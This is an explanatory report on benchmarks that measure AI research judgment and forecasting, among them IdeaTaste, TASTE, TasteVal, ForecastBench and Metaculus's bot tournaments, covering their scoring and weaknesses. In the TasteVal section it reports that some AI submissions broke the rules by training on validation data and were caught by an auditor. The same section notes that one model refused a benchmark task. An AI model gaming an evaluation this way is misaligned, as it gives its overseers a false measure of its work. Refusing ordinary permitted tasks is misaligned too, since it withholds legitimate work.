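Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, asked models to propose research instead of judging it. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals, and compared the proposals with papers that appeared between January and August 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. None was a leading model, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems.

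The comparison covers citations and ideas. The citation overlap between a proposal and a paper is the number of sources both cite divided by the number either cites. Each proposal receives its overlap with the closest paper, and each paper receives its overlap with the closest proposal. The citation score combines the average for proposals with the average for papers. To compare ideas, one model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model checks each 2026 paper against the five most similar proposals and records which headings match.

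Rarer matches get more weight. If a fraction p of human papers match another human paper under a heading, such as problem or approach, that heading has a weight of −log₂ p. Among human papers on machine learning systems, 28.3% match another on the problem and 4.0% on the approach, so the weights are about 1.8 and 4.6.

Human papers do not match one another closely either, with idea scores from 10.5% to 13.9% depending on the area. Zhong and colleagues use these figures as the human level. On average, the AI proposals reached 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level may be a little inflated, since papers from the summer of 2026 could build on papers from that winter, which the agents never saw. Each set also had only 300 proposals, far fewer than the number of human papers, but scores rose only slightly when Zhong and colleagues enlarged some sets to the size of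 the human literature.

The proposals matched human papers on the problem much more often than on the approach. One 2026 paper addressed the delay in loading parts of a large model that are not already in fast memory. Its approach was to retrain the component that selects the parts so that it would reuse recent ones. A proposal on the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and predict which parts it would need. The benchmark counts the proposal's approach as a miss, but a reader could reasonably think either approach worth trying.

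Zhong and colleagues recognised that a proposal with no human counterpart might be a good idea that the field had overlooked. They asked eleven reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Reviewers rated proposals without a human counterpart 26 points below the papers on a 100-point scale of expected success, and proposals with one 15 points below. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions, and that low matching reflects poor taste rather than just different preferences.

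That evidence is weaker than it looks. Both groups of proposals trailed the papers by the same 11 points in overall rating. The reviewers marked 86% of the proposals as AI-written, so the blinding hardly worked. Their estimates of success are also expert opinions, and reviewers may doubt an approach because it is unfamiliar. Differences between the models are further evidence against using matches with human ideas to measure taste. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and received the highest, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers.

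### What filtering for agreement removes

The conformity objection applies to all four answer keys. A scientist who backed an unpopular idea that later proved right would have scored badly on any of them until the field accepted the idea. TASTE is open to this objection at several stages. During the automated selection, Baig and colleagues favoured proposals that resembled human-written ones, which in their view raised quality but reduced novelty. Raters had instructions to concentrate on areas where an experienced researcher would agree with their preferences. Two researchers labelled 65 of the 92 pairs, so a model's score depends largely on how well it matches their taste.

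Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more important and easier to carry out. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and harder to carry out, so the labels do not simply favour safe ideas. The models' own preferences followed their ratings of importance and had little to do with novelty. This suggests that the researchers were more adventurous than the models, at least among proposals that had survived the earlier selection.

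The filter for agreement probably does more harm. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to classify the causes of 129 disagreements in the discussions. More careful reading or wider knowledge could settle about 37% of them, in which someone misread the proposal, the text was confusing, the question was ambiguous, or a researcher did not know of earlier work. In another 44%, researchers expected different things of a technique or of future AI systems, or gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project. These judgments make up research taste, and the filter keeps many pairs that depend on them out of the benchmark.

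In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal for a simple first check of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces. Her partner found the idea unoriginal and preferred another proposal. They agreed to differ, and her final score for both proposals was 3. Her scores could not produce a question for TASTE, which requires a gap of at least two points.

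Only 50 of the 135 proposals remain in the benchmark, and only eight of those had a score of 4 or 5. TASTE therefore mostly tests whether a model can tell a weak proposal from a decent one, whereas the head of a laboratory more often has to choose between two good ones. Baig and colleagues filtered for agreement because they had no other way to decide the right answer, and without the filter the labels were barely better than noise. They recommend asking future raters only about their own narrow specialities, which should reduce the disagreements about how well techniques work. Settling a disagreement between two specialists would still require running the experiments, as the benchmark TasteVal does for machine learning tasks.

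## Scoring research judgment by running the experiments

Experimental results are a better standard for scoring research judgment than a research community's opinion, because they can show that a popular idea fails or that an unpopular one works. Running experiments is expensive, so some teams test whether a model could have predicted the results of experiments that others have already published. TasteVal costs more because the model chooses its own experiments and then sees the results.

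### Predicting which of two ideas works better

AI papers usually compare a new method with older ones on several benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) turned these comparisons into questions. Each states a research goal and describes two methods without their results. The right answer is the method that won on more benchmarks. Both sets of results come from the same paper, because different papers may use different data or settings. The team dropped ties and paid students to check the questions against the original papers. That left 1,585 test questions, each with at least one method published after June 1, 2024, the knowledge cut-off of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

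GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even when it could search earlier papers, and other leading models of the time did about as well. After the team fine-tuned it on 6,000 older pairs, it scored 77%.

Wen and colleagues describe the models' original scores as no better than guessing, but their scoring rule was strict. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and got no credit if it contradicted itself. Tossing a coin for each answer would score 25%. A model that contradicted itself on 30% of pairs and scored 52% overall would be right on 74% of the others. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from greater consistency rather than better judgment.

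For a human baseline, the team recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, compared with 64.4% for the fine-tuned system. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were in, raised the human score to 60.0%. The system beat the majority vote by seven pairs, and each score has a margin of error of about 14 points. Unlike the researchers, the system had trained on thousands of similar questions. The researchers also agreed little about what would work. Individuals matched their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each vote helps to form the majority.

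A system could do well on this test by spotting which method is the paper's own, since authors seldom publish a method that loses. Wen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing descriptions did not mislead the system. The team also had a language model suggest other features the system might favour, and kept 289. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the winner had more of the feature and 68.5% on pairs where it did not. The system seems to rely somewhat on surface cues, especially complexity and specialisation, but they don't explain most of its success.

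Unpublished ideas make a cleaner test because no model can have read about them. In an earlier study, researchers had carried out 35 new ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system correctly predicted the result for 21 of the 33 ideas (63.6%) that clearly beat or lost to an existing method. Someone who guessed at random, but gave the same answer whichever order the two methods were shown in, would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

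*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark. Under the same two-order rule, a small fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%, and GPT-5 without fine-tuning scored 61.1%. The study had no human baseline. The small model was right on 71% of the pairs with the closest results and about 85% of the rest. One would expect a model with real skill to do better on the easier pairs in this way, but GPT-5 did not.

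Much of the small model's skill did not transfer. On 705 pairs from fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. These pairs were probably harder, since GPT-5's score fell too, but it fell by 15 points and the small model's fell by 31. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did better on new material and scored 67.5% on the test set Wen and colleagues built. However, its stated reasons had become superficial, and it sometimes preferred an idea for being more recent when neither description contained a date.

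In these studies, models choose between two finished methods, whereas working researchers have to design an experiment, interpret its result, and use that interpretation to design the next one.

### How TasteVal separates judgment from coding

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built eight machine learning tasks for *TasteVal* in which an AI model directs a series of experiments. They keep the tasks secret to keep them out of models' training data, but they published the instructions for one they did not use. In that task, the model selects 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that small model predicts unseen text in each language. All languages count equally, but the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.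 The model must decide how often to repeat the scarce languages and how to filter out spam and website menus.

The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words but never writes the code. For example, it might ask for equal shares of every language with no filtering, as a baseline for later selections. Another AI agent, called the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 processor and reports the results without interpreting them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between scores should come from the Researcher. One AI monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another rejects reports that contain advice.

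A run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time, and the Researcher can do any amount of reasoning within those limits. It sees its scores on a validation set, but its final result is its score on a separate test set. An AI auditor looked for submissions that broke the rules, most often by training on the validation data, and Jaffe and Sherburn discarded those they confirmed had done so. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the strongest models.

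The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline. Each model's score on a task is its average over six attempts, so to beat the baseline it has to do better on average than the best of about three experts.

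The setup favoured the models in one respect. The monitor rejected 5.6 of the experts' experiments per run, mostly for being too vague, but only 0.5 of Claude Opus 5.5's. Rejections used no processor time and became much less frequent for the experts by the end of a run, so they probably frustrated the experts more than they lowered their scores.

### Measuring speed and final results

Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste as efficiency with computing. Their main measure is

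compute multiplier = (computing the expert needs to reach a score) / (computing the model needs to reach the same score).

If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a final score and the model reaches that score after 20, the compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. When the model is weaker, the comparison uses the model's final score instead, so if the expert passed that score after 4 hours, the multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1. Each run has one processor and does one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means the model finishes in half the time on the same hardware. It does not mean the model needs only half as many processors, because a large cluster allows more experiments at once but not more rounds of learning from the results.

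The performance multiplier ignores speed and compares final results:

performance multiplier = (model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score),

where the naive score comes from a deliberately weak solution. If the model in the example used its last 20 hours to get half as far again above the naive score as the expert did, its performance multiplier would be 1.5.

The compute multiplier becomes uninformative far from the expert's level. Every model that finishes below the expert's first submission gets the same value, and any progress a model makes after overtaking the expert doesn't count. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5.0 is closest to it in time, then convert the result into expert units. The conversion uses models that overlap with two of these reference points, and its rate varies up to ninefold between tasks.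 The newest models' multipliers are estimates based on comparison with Opus 5.0 rather than directly with the experts.

### What the models scored

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
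| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the expert level. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, but when Jaffe and Sherburn left that task out of all the scores, the model's multiplier was almost the same, at 2.25. An unusually easy or hard set of tasks would raise or lower all the models' scores together, so the trend is more reliable than any single score.

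An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including processor time and all the AI agents. An average expert run cost $9,123, most of it salary at $119 an hour. The compute multiplier doesn't account for this difference, and models might do even better if they could spend as much as the experts. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53% more. The interval for that estimate was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect on efficiency.

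### Why the two trends differ

The best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. In the same runs, the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

Diminishing returns probably explain most of the difference. Early in a run, a few sensible experiments improve the score a lot, but later gains are small and slow. Suppose that near the end of a run, each doubling of processor time adds 0.1 to the score, and the expert scores 1.0 after 40 hours. With the same processor time, a model that is twice as efficient scores 1.1, and one that is four times as efficient scores 1.2. The second model's compute multiplier is double the first's, but its score is only 9% higher. The real figures look similar. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier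 rose 2.7-fold and the performance multiplier rose 13%.

Weaker models show the opposite pattern, because they finish at scores that experts pass early, while improvement is still fast. From o1 to GPT-5, the performance multiplier rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier only 1.7-fold. Steady growth in final scores would therefore make the compute multiplier appear to accelerate as models approached the expert level. This effect, rather than a sudden improvement in the models, may explain some of the break in December 2025.

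Results at shorter budgets fit this explanation. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run off at 5 hours, where returns are still high, the performance multiplier doubled faster (every 10.5 months) and the compute multiplier more slowly. The contrast between the trends is also less certain than it appears from the headline numbers. The performance multiplier's largest change came at the same date, the release of GPT-5.2, but it is too small to distinguish from noise (p = 0.12).

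The 3.0-month figure matters most to a laboratory that is waiting for processors. It does not mean that the quality of AI research doubles every three months. With the full 40 hours, Opus 5.5 beat the naive score by a margin 14% larger than that of the best experts.

### How much of this is taste

Separating the Researcher from the Coder does not seem to have distorted the scores. Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.80 when it did both jobs as a single agent and 0.84 with the jobs separated. It is less clear whether the skill that remains after removing the coding should be called taste.

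Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions from 18 models by originality. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe and adjusts its settings, a "composed" one combines published parts in a new way, a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one part, and an "invented" one includes a part that does not exist in the literature. None of the 540 submissions counted as invented, and none of about 1,600 other experiments (including failed ones) from the most successful runs did either.

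The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The models' lack of invention is therefore not evidence that they are less original than experts. It suggests that both people and models can do well on these tasks within 40 hours by sensibly choosing and combining known methods. Modest originality does seem to help, since most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while most from runs above that level were composed. But TasteVal provides little evidence about whether a model could invent a new kind of method, and progress could slow if the easier improvements run out.

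The tasks also provide a quick and reliable measure of progress, which researchers often lack. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, so TasteVal tests the part of research in which Kahneman and Klein would expect people to develop good intuition. To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring method on four tasks, telling the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version, so the models were compared with people who had a metric, and the lower multipliers understate how the models would do in a fair contest.

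Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and those scores often predicted the real score poorly. Deciding what to measure is a large part of research judgment, but in the standard version of TasteVal that decision is already made for the Researcher.

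Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also seldom abandoned an idea partway through, and it bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1 still had an estimated multiplier of 1.72, probably because mistaking luck for progress does little harm on tasks with such low noise. The same habit could waste months in a field with slow experiments and noisy results.

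Models were also only moderately good at predicting what their experiments would show. Jaffe and Sherburn gave them 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, along with the previous results in each run, and asked them to predict the next score. The researchers measured errors relative to the usual change between consecutive scores. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, and even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least about 0.21 because training varies randomly. The best models' errors were about halfway between the two. The error has been falling by only about 0.05 a year, so better prediction is unlikely to explain much of the recent rise in the compute multiplier.

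Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, distinguish strategic taste (choosing what to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to go about it). TasteVal tests only tactical taste, and a model could be good at one kind without the other. Judging safety proposals is closer to strategic taste, and models did worse at it than researchers in the test by Baig and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues let models choose their own problems, but scored the proposals against published papers, not results. Scoring a model's choice of problem by results would mean carrying out whole projects, including ones that researchers would normally reject. Even the small unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used took about 103 hours each.

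## Live forecasting tournaments as tests of judgment

In a forecasting tournament, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, such as an election result or next month's inflation rate, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Because real events supply the answers, nobody has to pay for an experiment. Strategic decisions depend on this kind of judgment, and a tournament can collect hundreds of scored judgments in a season.

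Training data cannot contain the answers to questions about the future, because those answers do not exist yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only questions that are still open when forecasters answer them. Earlier tests used events that happened after a model's training data ended. Karger and colleagues point out that developers' stated end dates may be wrong, that later stages of training can add newer facts, and that the questions in these tests expire as new models come out. Forecasters can still find other people's estimates of the answers to open questions, which has caused one of the main disputes about the results.

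### One question from start to finish

Every night, a ForecastBench program collects material from four prediction markets and forecasting platforms and five collections of data, such as share prices, counts of protests and temperature records. On July 12, 2024, it recorded an average temperature of 17.95°C at the weather station in Abbeville, a town in northern France. It then filled in a template to produce a question about the probability that a later date would be warmer there than July 21, the deadline for forecasts.

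AI teams received the question a day before the deadline, in a set of 1,000, too many for a person to answer by hand in that time. They gave a separate probability for each of eight later dates, from one week to ten years ahead. After each date, the program looks up the published temperature and records a 1 if that day was warmer than July 21 and a 0 if not. The first date was July 28, 2024, and the last is in July 2034.

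ForecastBench takes its market questions from forecasting platforms. Unlike its dataset questions, each needs only one probability. One example is whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of the world's banana exports before 2035. The platform's crowd put the chance at 48% when ForecastBench collected the question. ForecastBench originally scored forecasts on open market questions against the crowd's latest estimate, then rescored them against the actual outcome once the platform settled the question.

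### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − o)².

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Forecasters do best by giving their honest opinion. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

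q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero only if f equals q. The second is the uncertainty of the event, which no forecaster can reduce and which is often much larger. Someone who says 70% when the true probability is 60% adds only 0.01 to an unavoidable 0.24. Two equally skilled forecasters can therefore have very different Brier scores if they answered different questions.

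The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by comparing two forecasters on the same question. Its head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot probability / human probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A bot here is any AI forecasting system. Suppose the bots say 60% and the humans say 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.70), or −15.4. If it does not, they had given 40% to the actual outcome and the humans 30%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.40/0.30), or +28.8.

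If the humans are exactly right and 70% of such events happen, the bots lose about 2.2 points per question on average. That average loss is hard to detect because the result on any single question is either −15 or +29. An 80% chance of detecting the humans' advantage at the 5% significance level would require about 690 questions like this one. A disagreement of ten percentage points is substantial, so a tournament with a hundred questions can miss differences that would matter to someone using the forecasts.

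### Likely parity on ForecastBench

In July 2024, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts on 200 questions from 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096. The public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

Two years later the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to turn these into a final probability.

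AI systems caught up first on dataset questions, in May 2026. By mid-July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median. The institute considers the market result more significant, because dataset questions suit a system that can quickly look up many past values, whereas market questions more often concern one-off events.

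These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a difference at least as large in that direction would appear 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind it was between 0.14 and 0.16. A noisy comparison can produce p-values this high even when there is a real difference. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

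### Metaculus's bots and professionals

Metaculus runs a separate check with a new human baseline each season. *FutureEval* (Metaculus, 2026) describes tournaments in which developers enter bots for prize money and hand-picked Pro Forecasters answer some of the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring tournament, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions and ten Pros forecast 99 of them. The Pros' questions comprised 63 yes-or-no, 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions.

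Wilson formed a team from the ten bots that ranked highest on questions the Pros did not answer, so that no bot could make the team through luck on the questions used to compare bots with Pros. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score in each season, including the results from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

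| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No (one-sided p = 0.247) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | No (two-sided p = 0.935) |

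The summer interval is estimated from the p-value. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability the Pros gave it, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 99.7%.

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck, since the two intervals do not overlap. The change from spring to summer could easily be luck (p = 0.784). The summer result is compatible with either the bots or the Pros leading by several points, so it does not show which team is better.

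The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, lets humans and bots compete individually. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that humans took the first two places in the latest Cup at the time and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on August 20, including first. Because the Cup has about fifty questions and more than a thousand entrants, luck strongly influences who finishes at the top.

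Rankings in the Cup also depend on how many questions people answer. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots, which use a simple standard prompt, came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

### A human baseline from 2024

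ForecastBench has not collected superforecasters' predictions since July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in how the comparison turns out, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

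When people and systems have answered different questions, the institute compares them by measuring each against the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, illustrates this. On the 57 settled market questions from 2024, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173, with a Brier score of 0.0830 against 0.1003 for the market price. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own, later questions. Parity on market questions therefore means that the superforecasters and Cassi's system had similar leads over the market, about two years apart.

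That comparison would be unfair if one set of questions made the market easier to beat. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, but correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. This correction doesn't account for any change in the prediction markets themselves. If they have become more accurate since 2024, the same lead is harder to achieve now, and the comparison understates what AI systems can do.

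Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, when its own research found that teams do better. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues describe a nine-day exercise in which the superforecasters could read and discuss each other's forecasts from about halfway through. They still had much less time to work together than a professional team would, and their forecasts stayed fixed after the exercise.

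The best evidence against the objection comes from the Metaculus tournaments, where Pros forecast at the same time as the bots. In July, Good Judgment cited those tournaments as showing that humans still led by a large margin. The spring and summer results, published since then, do not support that claim. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December.

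### Market prices in the prompt

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before the deadline, so a system can do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

Dominus calculated the score that a forecaster would get by copying the price every time. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score after an adjustment for difficulty. Higher is better. These were the figures for market questions in August 2026:

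| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models would have been more accurate if they had simply repeated the price. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters do significantly beat the price if only those two are tested (p = 0.004 and 0.017), which Dominus considers fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

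The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts. The prices therefore don't give AI systems an unfair advantage over the humans. But because forecasters can see the prices, the market score measures how much they can add to a crowd's estimate. Both Cassi's system and the superforecasters added a little, and the difference between them is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

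Many of the questions also leave little room for judgment. About half were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered the outcome nearly settled. Good Judgment complains that others, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about a dataset. It would prefer questions from people who have decisions to make.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had dipped below 90%. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because the Federal Reserve makes about eight such decisions a year, and a forecaster gains little by being certain of an outcome that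 market prices already implied was very likely.

### Crowds against single systems

ForecastBench compares each AI system with the median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question. Individual errors tend to cancel out, so the median is usually more accurate than most of the forecasters who contribute to it. A system that matches the median is therefore probably more accurate than the typical superforecaster. However, the leading systems also combine many forecasts, which makes this closer to a comparison between two crowds.

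Metaculus separates these effects by ranking both teams and individuals. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, even though the teams were nearly level. In summer, only four of them did. The best bots have therefore gained on the Pros individually too, but the ten-bot team's score still overstates how strong they are alone. Adding more bots does not help indefinitely. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

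In spring, the Pros had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so the copying problem on ForecastBench doesn't arise in the same form, although a bot may find a similar question on a public prediction market.

### Replaying past questions

Live tournaments are slow. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it puts a new system on its main leaderboard, and a forecast made a year ahead can't be scored until the year has passed. Developers who want quicker feedback ask a model about events that have already been settled and limit it to information from before each event.

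Replaying past questions brings back the problem of contamination. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that later information can leak into a replay in many ways, and that even a sound score may be a poor guide to real-world forecasting. The paper urges caution about claims that models had matched or beaten humans.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, measured how often date-filtered searches leak the answers to forecasting questions. Starting on September 14, 2026, they searched for 150 open prediction-market questions on four commercial search services every two days and recorded the results. After the events, they repeated the searches for 60 questions, using filters that should have removed newer pages. The filtered results from one service, Exa, practically gave away the answer to 92% of the questions. For two others the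 figures were 60% and 43%, and the fourth had no suitable filter.

Web pages change while their dates stay the same. A page that previewed a football match may later report the result, and many pages have no date at all. This had a large effect on scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 with the search results that Tao and colleagues recorded before the events, and 0.080 with filtered results that Exa returned afterwards. The second score alone would make the model look like an exceptionally good forecaster.

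Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tried to keep later information out of replays. Their agents could search an archive of old news, plus live web pages that another model had screened. The screening model saw neither the question nor its answer, so it could not favour evidence that pointed to the right outcome. It withheld 16% of pages. A more careful check of 3,087 pages found only 14 (0.5%) that had passed despite revealing later information. But the team could see the outcomes when it wrote some of its 287 questions, which could affect its choice of questions.

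The best agents in this test were about as accurate as the market on 54 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. In the test by Tao and colleagues, where models read only the recorded search results and never saw the market price, all four models did worse than the market, with Brier scores from 0.217 to 0.244 compared with the market's 0.176. The two tests used different models and questions, and 54 questions is a small sample, so their results do not clearly conflict.

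In both tests, forecasting scores also depended heavily on research. Changing the search service moved Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models differed by only 0.027 when given the same evidence. Tao and colleagues had Gemini diagnose the worst forecasts, given the outcomes. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misread information. Wang and colleagues found that models gained more from searching if they read more pages, but models that were more accurate without searching did not gain more.

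Some mistakes were failures of judgment. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. The models had all read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so traffic would have to be almost exactly at the maximum for the answer to be yes. Three of them still put the chance at between 43% and 60%, while the market put it at 6%. A tournament score combines such errors with failures to find the right page, so the score alone cannot show which problem a system needs to fix.

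### From forecasts to decisions

Forecasters in a tournament answer questions that someone else chose, and their answers are rarely enough to decide what to do. To decide on a merger, for example, a company needs forecasts of its profits with and without the deal.

Early models were poor at reasoning about pairs of events. In the 2024 ForecastBench round, Karger and colleagues asked models for the probability that both of two events would happen, that neither would, or that only one would. Adding these questions widened the best model's gap to the superforecasters from 0.026 to 0.054, even though the superforecasters' figures were calculated by assuming the two events were independent. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions and found that it did significantly worse on them than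 on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters and that they expected a better measurement within a few months.

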